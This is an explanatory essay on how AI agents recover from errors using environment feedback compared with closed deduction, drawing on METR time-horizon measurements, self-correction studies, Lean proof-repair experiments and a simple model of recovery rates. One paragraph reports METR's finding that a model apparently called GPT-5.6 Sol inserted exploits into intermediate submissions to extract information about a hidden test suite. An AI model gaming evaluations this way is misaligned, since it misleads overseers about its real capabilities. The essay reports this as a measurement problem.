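# Error recovery from environment feedback in AI agents, compared with closed deduction

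## Agents, closed deduction and task horizons

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the model's chosen actions and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next action. Coding agents, the most familiar kind, read and change files and run programs and tests until they hand in a result or exhaust their budget. Error recovery means that an agent repairs a wrong step before it ruins the task. A model that works through a logic problem from stated premises has much less information for finding its mistakes, because it gets no feedback from outside its own text. This difference matters for the task horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress. A model's task horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

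### One wrong step in two tasks

Consider ten rules for routing parcels. Rule one sends parcels for France to belt 4 and all others to belt 7. Rule two puts a blue label on whatever is on belt 4 and a green label on whatever is on belt 7. The rules go on in this way, each with two cases, until rule ten assigns one of two vans. A model receives the rules, has to say which van takes a parcel for Lyon, and must answer in one pass. Suppose that it applies three rules correctly and takes the fourth the wrong way round. It may then apply the other six perfectly, to a value that is already wrong. The answer is a van, as it should be, and nothing in the rules clashes with it. (With two-way rules a second slip would turn the answer right again, which is luck and has nothing to do with correction.)

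Suppose an agent has to fix a function that should count the working days between two dates, both included, but returns four for Monday to Friday. The agent opens the file and finds a loop that stops one day early. It first makes a poor repair by adding one to the total at the end. When it runs the project's tests, the Monday-to-Friday case passes, but a Monday-to-Sunday case fails because the function now returns six instead of five. The agent removes its addition, makes the loop run through the last date, and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it submits the fix.

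Each task contains one wrong step. In the parcel problem, the error carries through every later inference and makes the final answer wrong. In the bug fix, the error shows up in a test result, which the agent sees while it can still change the code. If no test had covered a range that ends on a weekend, the agent would probably have submitted its first repair.

The bug fix follows the loop common to agents of this kind. The model produces an action, such as a command or an edit. The environment, here a file system and a test runner, returns an observation, such as command output, an error message or a test result. This observation is environment feedback. The model then produces its next action with the observation in its context. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, passes its actions to the environment and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools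 of Anthropic and OpenAI, are scaffolds.

A step is one turn of this loop, made up of a piece of reasoning and one action. In a deduction, a step is one inference. A run is an agent's attempt at a task, from first step to last. The bug fix was a run of six steps: open the file, edit, test, edit, test, submit. An error is a wrong step or the wrong state it leaves behind, and the agent may or may not correct it later. A failure is a run that ends without completing the task. The bug fix therefore contains an error but no failure, while in the parcel problem the error led to a failure. A success rate counts only failures, so it does not directly measure errors.

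Closed deduction means deriving an answer from stated premises with no tools, execution or outside checks along the way. A model may still write out, reread and revise its reasoning, but it has to find its own mistakes without new information. How hard that is depends partly on inference depth, the number of dependent inference steps in a deduction. The parcel problem has depth ten because each rule takes the previous rule's output as its input. Ten parcels with one rule each would also take ten inferences, but at depth one, so a mistake on one parcel would make only one of the ten answers wrong.

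Recent models can handle some of this work without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) examines OpenAI's flagship model answering without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It roughly estimates the 50% horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is loose because the model came close to saturating the task suite. Astra did much better on tasks that need serial reasoning, including multi-hop look-ups, which resemble the parcel problem. The estimate comes from different tasks than the agent horizons below, so the gap between the two doesn't measure what feedback contributes.

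### How METR measures a task horizon

The agent horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The original collection held 170 tasks. The shortest took a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, while one eight-hour task required writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a program that back-tests trades. The timings come from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated themselves.

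Agents then attempted the same tasks, each agent being a model together with a scaffold. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task; METR now uses six runs. The scoring reduces each run to success or failure, with a threshold set at human performance where a task has a continuous score. For each agent the researchers then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t* that a task takes:

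p(success) = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *h* and β are fitted for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. An agent with that slope and a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Researchers disagree about what can be inferred about recovery from the shape of such a curve.

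The percentages combine variation between tasks with variation between runs of the same task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Chance slips within a run could explain the mixed results, but they are a poor explanation for the tasks that the agent never completes.

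The horizon measures human labour. METR states that it is not the time an agent can work by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not measure the number of steps an agent takes. Agents often take fewer actions than people because they can write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial, and they have less to look up. Converting a horizon in hours to a number of steps requires assuming how many steps an agent takes per hour of human labour, which can vary between models. Inferring a horizon from per-step accuracy requires the same assumption.

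METR also excludes long tasks that are only collections of short ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. As in a deep deduction, later parts of this work depend on earlier ones, but the system gives feedback at every step.

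### Current values and their limits

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, reaching 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. In January, METR (2026) announced an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. On that suite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for that estimate as 5 to 66 hours. A suite can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if it includes tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

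In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a value of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported in June that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

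In its June summary, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than for any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. The model's time-horizon estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating runs, and METR endorsed neither figure. METR scores many tasks with tests that the agent cannot see. In one form of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. This gave the model environment feedback that the task was meant to withhold, so a horizon that included such runs would overstate what the model can do with ordinary feedback.

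METR revised the measurement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An agent gets little feedback on this kind of work before it submits, though that may not be why the results were poor.

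The horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. One of the original paper's main authors wrote, in a METR note on the metric's limits, that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower than for software. Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed on its internal research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is still below 50%, on tasks much shorter than METR's horizons for the leading models of early 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% horizon on such internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart.

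Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own software. The kind of task probably accounts for some of the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR has conceded that very few of them are "punishing", a passage Witkin quotes against it in *Against the METR graph*. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. The benchmark therefore seems to measure agents where recovering from mistakes is comparatively easy, and its horizons should not be applied to work in which mistakes do serious damage or are slow to show.

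### Three questions about recovery

An agent that repairs some of its errors can have a longer task horizon than its per-step accuracy alone would allow, and the size of the gain depends on the share of errors it repairs.

Error recovery would make time horizons grow faster only if each generation of agents repaired a larger share of its errors than the last. If the share stayed constant, all horizons would be longer, but the doubling time would stay roughly the same. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main drivers of the trend. They base this on failed runs by two older OpenAI models, in which repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by o1. This evidence is suggestive, but o1 was failing at harder tasks, and a sample of failed runs leaves out the runs that succeeded because the agent recovered.

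The fitted curve cannot show how often successful runs depend on recovery, because the bug fix above, where the agent's first repair was wrong, counts the same as a run in which the agent changed the loop correctly at once. Finding out requires reading the transcripts of successful runs step by step.

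## The same deduction with and without an outside check

The bug fix and the parcel problem differ in more than feedback. One involves code and the other a list of rules, and a model may be better at code. To find out what feedback contributes, researchers have to keep the deduction the same and add or remove an outside check. They have used answer keys, reminders of a correct intermediate value, and proof assistants, which are programs that verify formal proofs.

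An outside check can provide a verdict on whether an attempt is right and a diagnosis of what went wrong. A failing test in a coding task usually provides both, and the parcel problem provides neither. Many feedback experiments combine the two, but they help in different ways, and recent work with proof assistants has begun to measure them separately.

### Revising an answer with no new information

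In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) surveyed the methods in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* and distinguished feedback a model gives itself from outside feedback, such as a code interpreter's error messages. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then tested intrinsic self-correction, their term for a model revising its answer using only its own abilities.

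The procedure used three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again with the review in its context. The model could review and revise its answer at most twice. Most of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 answered all of these questions (1,319 from GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA), and the other models answered a random sample of 200 from each set.

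Earlier studies had reported large gains from procedures like this one. Huang and colleagues traced the gains to the answer key. The earlier researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as the two matched. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways, with these results in percent correct:

| Model and question set | First answer | Revision, answer key decides when to stop | Two rounds of revision, no answer key |
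|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key can only raise a score, because the model retries only the questions it got wrong. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out an option. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it turned a right one into a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

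Huang and colleagues also compared methods using the same number of model responses, since revision takes extra calls. In multi-agent debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. Two rounds of debate took nine responses and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency, reached 88.2%. Another reported gain came from an incomplete first prompt. In a writing task that required the model to use every word on a list, the original instructions made that requirement clear only during the review. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words in one call, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

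The evidence that models don't gain accuracy by reviewing their own answers is stronger than the evidence for how much accuracy they lose. GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 90.0% on 200 GSM8K problems, a difference of three problems, after a neutral review prompt stating that its answer could be correct or incorrect. Llama 2, the weaker model, fell much further under the same prompt, from 62.0% to 36.5%.

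Later studies disagree about how far the result extends. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains from both intrinsic and external correction, though external correction gave steadier gains. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect varies with the task, which would explain part of the disagreement. Small models still do poorly. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave models the correct answer and tested whether they could then find and fix their reasoning errors. Longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

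Reasoning models have also changed what this type of experiment measures. They write a long chain of thought before they answer, and reinforcement learning has probably taught them to do some checking in it. Any correction they make there counts toward the first answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models in its panel and tests an additional revision after they finish deliberating. This measures what one more review adds but can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

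### Long deductions and contaminated histories

In a deduction with many steps, the model has to build on its own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies this with a deliberately easy task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The messages the model receives never show whether its last total was right, so it has no outside check even though it is in a conversation.

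Sinha and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with reasoning switched off. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't simply due to earlier errors carrying forward.

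To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, accuracy was somewhat below its starting value because of the long context. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and they suspect it arises because a language model tends to continue the pattern in its context. The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all run without thinking, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

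With thinking, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. Models without thinking also improved when the researchers cut old turns out of the context. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring the faulty record rather than finding and correcting its errors.

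Telling the models to check themselves worked less well. In another test, they had to verify the previous total at every turn, recomputing the whole sum if necessary, before handling the new word. The Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, but they used up their context sooner and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Such a check is itself a deduction that the same model can get wrong.

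Thinking also let models complete much longer tasks in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could sum at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest open models managed no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps would require an error rate of about one in ten thousand per step. It may instead have made more errors and caught some of them, but we can't tell from the final sums. Addition is an unusually easy test because a model can in principle add many numbers in parallel. A version with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, showed the same large benefit from thinking.

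*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy falls steeply with length in reasoning models too. It tested 15 models, most with reasoning training, on written arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in which each step combines two earlier results. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. The average accuracy of the first answer fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Accuracy fell by a further 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back, not just the most recent ones.

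Panda and colleagues also counted how often a model gave a wrong answer and then a right one in the same output. Accepting any answer in the output, instead of only the first, raised average accuracy by just 0.03 percentage points, so the models almost never recovered once they had committed to an answer. This measure misses errors that a model repairs in its reasoning before it first answers. The fall to 20% also has causes besides faulty inference. Over the same range, the share of outputs with any readable answer dropped by about 25 points, models increasingly skipped steps, and some of the long multiplications produced enormous numbers. The study did not include commercial frontier models.

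### Backtracking inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model often interrupts its chain of thought with something like "wait" and returns to an earlier step. This gives it no outside information, but redoing a calculation can still expose a mistake in the first attempt. Several groups have tried to measure how much this internal check helps.

One way to study error recovery is to insert faulty reasoning into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often still reached the correct final answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) ran similar experiments and found recovery even in models without reasoning training.

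Planted errors may be easier for a model to correct than its own, which looked right to it when it made them. Training experiments in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) point in this direction. Models trained on artificial errors and their corrections did not learn to correct their own errors, even when the artificial ones covered a plausible range of mistakes.

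Studies of natural errors report more modest numbers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the recovery rates of thinking models and ordinary instruction-tuned models, defined as the share of outputs with at least one detected failure that still reached the correct final answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered two to three times as often, but their rate on one of these, a set of visual puzzles, was only 23%. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, the two kinds of model recovered at similar rates. On LogiQA2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate overall.

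In the same comparison, thinking models did better on MathVista and on MMMU, another benchmark with images, because they made fewer mistakes. Logical failures appeared in 32 to 45% of their outputs, compared with 53 to 55% for the ordinary models, while recovery rates were about the same. A higher score after reasoning training is therefore poor evidence of better recovery unless someone has also counted the errors.

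The amount of backtracking is also an unreliable sign of correctness. On mathematics benchmarks, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports fewer backtracks in correct chains of thought than in incorrect ones for every model tested, although the backtracks in correct chains were usually longer. Hard problems may cause both the backtracking and the wrong answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite association in models that reason in internal states instead of written text. These models settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The answer they abandoned was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, and 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer.

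Noticing an error seems to be harder than repairing it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models of modest size, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The models turned away from faulty paths when researchers inserted a signal of uncertainty into their reasoning, but they rarely produced such a signal themselves at the right moment. Repair was also difficult, and the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they knew where the error was.

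### Adding information from outside

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, compared the same task with and without outside help. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, kept a ledger. Each message contained one record, and the model had to report, among other things, how many it had processed. It never miscounted in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers, at about step 100, so that the count was ten too high.

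In all 20 runs the model continued from the false count and never corrected it. Serval repeated the 20 runs with a short reminder of the last valid count before each message, and every run returned to the true count within two steps. The model, the task and the planted error were the same, so the reminder accounts for the difference. However, the reminder gave the correct value at every step, which is more help than a verdict or a diagnosis, and few environments provide that. Extra text can also do harm, since a block of irrelevant content before each message made the count fail in 20 of 20 runs.

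Code interpreters and logic solvers can also help by carrying out the deduction themselves. Panda and colleagues computed their reference answers with a short program that reads each procedure and executes it line by line. A model that passed the procedure to such a program would have to copy it correctly, but the program would execute the 95 dependent steps. Panda and colleagues did not test this, and they name agents with tools as future work. The parcel rules would suit a solver just as well. As Sinha and colleagues note, such tools move execution from a probabilistic model to a reliable program, although much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over.

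A better score with an interpreter is thus weak evidence of error recovery. The model may have corrected its program after an error message, or it may have written a correct program at once and avoided the long deduction. Huang and colleagues expected feedback to help on problems that come with unit tests, because running the code shows whether the program is correct and the error messages help the model fix it. A more controlled setting is needed to measure how much the pass/fail result and the error message each help.

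### Proof assistants

Most of this research uses the proof assistant Lean. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Lean accepts or rejects each tactic, and a rejection comes with an error message, such as an unknown name or a mismatch between two types. A deduction in Lean is not closed, because the model receives environment feedback on its steps.

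Lean's verdict is useful even if the model learns nothing from it. Suppose each independent attempt at a proof has a 2% chance of being correct. Without a checker, the model has to submit one attempt and is right 2% of the time. With Lean, it can make 64 attempts and keep any that passes, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. This procedure, called resampling, uses no information from earlier attempts, so it is the proper baseline for judging whether error messages help.

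Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, made that comparison on difficult problems from MiniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with thinking disabled, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised prover. For each problem, they kept one of the model's own failed proofs fixed and varied what the model saw before it tried again. The table gives the number of problems each model solved in at least one of four tries.

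| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
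| The same, with its failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 | 16 |
| The same, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Seeing its own failed proof hurt each model. Qwen copied the failed proof in about 17% of its tries and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. When the models saw a failed proof of a different theorem instead, copying almost disappeared and success recovered. Adding the error message made up the loss for Qwen, but a message from another problem helped much less. Most of the benefit from the correct message came from 50 problems in which the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. The message had no effect on DeepSeek-Prover's success. No condition with feedback was clearly better than asking for a correct proof without feedback.

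Li and Li also let the models make up to 64 attempts in a row, on 11 problems each. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it could see its earlier proofs and their error messages, and in 62.8% when it started fresh each time, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. Repair also used more tokens, because every attempt had to include the history. Qwen's average repair attempt took about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh one. When repair and fresh attempts were given equal total tokens, the gap widened for both models.

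These results concern models that received feedback in a prompt and had no special training in this form of repair, and such training may matter a good deal. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier finding that refinement with compiler feedback is 32 to 128 times as efficient as resampling. *Compile to Compress* (2026) offers a reason. Resampling always draws from the same distribution, so it needs an enormous number of attempts to find a proof that the model is unlikely to write, whereas each error message shifts the distribution for the next attempt.

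*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested the repair of single proof steps. Its search program sampled several candidate tactics at each point in a proof. When Lean rejected one, a separate model trained on examples of proof repair received the tactic and the error message and proposed a correction. On 1,990 theorems, repair raised the share proved at every sampling budget, by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The first repair attempt accounted for at least 84% of the gain, and nearly all of the gain came from shallow errors.

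But repair takes time, and Deng and colleagues recommend comparing settings with similar runtimes. With one candidate per step, a single repair raised the success rate from 7.1% to 9.0% in almost the same time. The advantage disappears with larger budgets. Searches with five candidates and one repair proved 33.5% of the theorems in an average of 192 seconds, while searches with eight candidates and no repair proved 34.8% in 201 seconds. The highest rates, nearly 39%, came from eight candidates with repair, but those searches took 367 seconds or more, and no setting without repair ran that long.

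Both studies found that error messages help most with superficial faults. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives an example of a deeper fault in a competing system, Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover that revises its proofs in response to Lean's errors. On a problem from the 1966 Putnam mathematics competition, Goedel-Prover-V2 built its proof on a faulty chain of lemmas. Its revisions kept the faulty chain, while independent restarts with the same computing budget found a valid proof. This is one theorem, chosen as an illustration, but it is consistent with the copying that Li and Li measured.

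### What an accepted proof leaves unchecked

Li and Li point out that an accepted proof is stronger evidence than passing a finite set of tests, because it establishes the formal statement in every case, given Lean's definitions and axioms. The proof doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a model translates the parcel rules into Lean and swaps the two cases of rule four. The model can then prove that the Lyon parcel goes into the wrong van. Lean accepts the proof because every step follows from the premises as written, and the translation error remains. A worse translation might include two contradictory premises. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof for either van.

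Lean rejects translations that are not well formed. Deng and colleagues sampled 200 problems from Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style problems translated into Lean, and kept only the 187 that compiled. A compiled statement can still have the wrong meaning, and detecting that requires comparing it with the original problem.

A checker can also reject work for reasons unrelated to the deduction. Thirty of Li and Li's problems used notation that their version of Lean's mathematical library no longer supported, so every attempt on them failed. Similarly, most of Qwen's benefit from error messages came from correcting outdated syntax. That feedback helped the model write valid Lean, which is part of the task but a different skill from finding the proof.

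### Feedback and the kind of task

No study measures how much each factor contributes to the difference between agents and closed deduction, but a verdict has a large effect in all of these experiments. On identical questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 5.5 to 48 points higher when an answer key decided when to stop than when they revised unaided. The 48-point gap is mostly due to unaided revision making answers worse. Resampling would not be possible without Lean's verdict. Error messages add less. They gave models without training in repair no clear advantage over a fresh attempt, and gave a trained repair model only a small one at equal runtime.

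Deduction itself does not seem to be the main obstacle. GPT-5 could sum more than two thousand numbers without any check, so a model with a low error rate can complete many steps of a closed task. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, thinking also helped without feedback. An outside verdict should therefore matter less for strong reasoning models on easy steps than it did for the models of 2023, and more where single steps are difficult. None of the experiments above tests this directly on the leading models of 2026.

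The kind of task also determines how often a check is available. Suppose a task has ten dependent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the only check comes at the end, a whole attempt succeeds about 11% of the time, and a model that restarts after each failure needs 93 steps on average. If every step is checked, the model can repeat just the step that failed, and it needs 12.5 steps on average. A Lean proof and a well-tested program allow frequent checks. The parcel problem allows none until someone writes the rules in a form that a program can check.

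All of the proof experiments used problems short enough to restart from scratch. An agent that finds an error three hours into a software task would lose far more by restarting, and it may be unable to undo some of its actions. Resampling competes well with repair when a fresh attempt takes little time or compute, so the Lean results probably understate the value of error messages in long tasks.

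## How much recovery lengthens the tasks an agent can finish

Take an agent that never repairs anything. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the run, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is p^n. The 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n at which this chance falls to one half:

H = ln 2 / (−ln p)

At p = 0.99 the horizon is 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is 693. Sinha and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the horizon for any required success rate s as ln s / ln p, rounded up. When the error rate q = 1 − p is small, −ln p is almost equal to q, so the 50% horizon is close to ln 2 / q.

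The formula can predict a current model's results on a suitable task. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps. In each step, the model multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant, keeps the last 16 digits and passes the result on. They had estimated Astra's error rate at 4.9% per step, which implies a 44.8% chance of completing a chain. Astra completed 51 of 100, a difference well within chance.

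Critics of language models have used the same arithmetic to argue that long outputs must collapse. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) names a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun as the most cited statement of this view. The algebra is sound, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and unrecoverable, which may not be true of a system with a checker. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions in their proposition, which they call illustrative, but the results of their running-total experiments went against the assumption of independence.

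### Exponential growth without any recovery

An agent's horizon can grow exponentially even with no recovery. Near p = 1, halving the error rate q doubles the horizon, so if q halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals. Sinha and colleagues calculated that a horizon of H steps requires a per-step accuracy of 2^(−1/H), which is 98.92% for 64 steps, 99.46% for 128, and 99.73% for 256. Each doubling requires about half as many percentage points of improvement in accuracy as the one before, so a test of single steps would show progress slowing while the horizon kept growing at the same rate. A steep line on METR's chart is therefore not evidence of recovery by itself.

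### Adding a recovery rate

Let r be the share of errors that the agent corrects before they ruin the run. A step now ruins the run only if it introduces an error and the agent fails to correct it, which happens with probability q(1 − r). The chance of finishing n steps is (1 − q(1 − r))^n, and the horizon becomes

H ≈ ln 2 / (q(1 − r))

With q = 0.01, the horizon is 69 steps at r = 0, about 231 at r = 0.7 and about 693 at r = 0.9. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten has the same horizon as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

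Recovery multiplies an agent's horizon by 1/(1 − r), so a small r adds little. Raising r from 0 to 10% lengthens the horizon by 11%, while raising r from 80% to 90% doubles the horizon. A rate of about 19%, which *ReflectPO* (2026) measured for the small open model Qwen3-8B, would make the horizon 23% longer than with no recovery.

The effect on growth follows from taking logarithms to base 2:

log₂ H ≈ log₂(ln 2) − log₂ q − log₂(1 − r)

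Halving q doubles the horizon, and so does halving the unrecovered share, 1 − r. If r stays the same, the last term doesn't change, and the horizon doubles exactly as often as it would without recovery. The table shows the horizon, in steps, for three generations of a hypothetical agent whose error rate halves with each generation.

| Error rate per step | No recovery | Recovery fixed at 70% | Recovery rising: 70%, 85%, 92.5% |
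|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 231 | 231 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 462 | 924 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 924 | 3,697 |

With recovery fixed at 70%, the horizon is 3.3 times as long as with no recovery in every generation, but it still only doubles from one generation to the next as the error rate halves. If the share of errors left unrecovered also halves, the horizon quadruples. The horizon grows faster than the error rate falls only while that share keeps shrinking. An agent that went from no recovery to 70% and then stopped improving at it would get a one-time gain of 1.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's long-run pace of 207 days per doubling.

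The same arithmetic shows how much recovery would have to improve to explain the faster trend METR has measured since 2024, a doubling time of 89 days. Suppose the error rate kept halving every 207 days, agents took the same number of steps per hour of human labour, and better recovery supplied all of the acceleration. The share of errors left unrecovered would have to halve about every 156 days, a 25-fold reduction in two years. An agent that left half of its errors uncorrected at the start would leave about 2% at the end. A faster fall in the error rate would produce the same curve, so the doubling times alone can't distinguish better recovery from fewer errors.

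Recovery could also make growth faster than exponential. If r rose by ten percentage points per generation from 50%, the factor 1/(1 − r) would go from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5, 10 and then infinity, even with q constant. Researchers have other reasons to expect such growth. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, finds it plausible that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth can never reach. It adds that there is little data on the shape of the curve. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* gives another argument, that a given increase in length adds less difficulty when tasks are already long.

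### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

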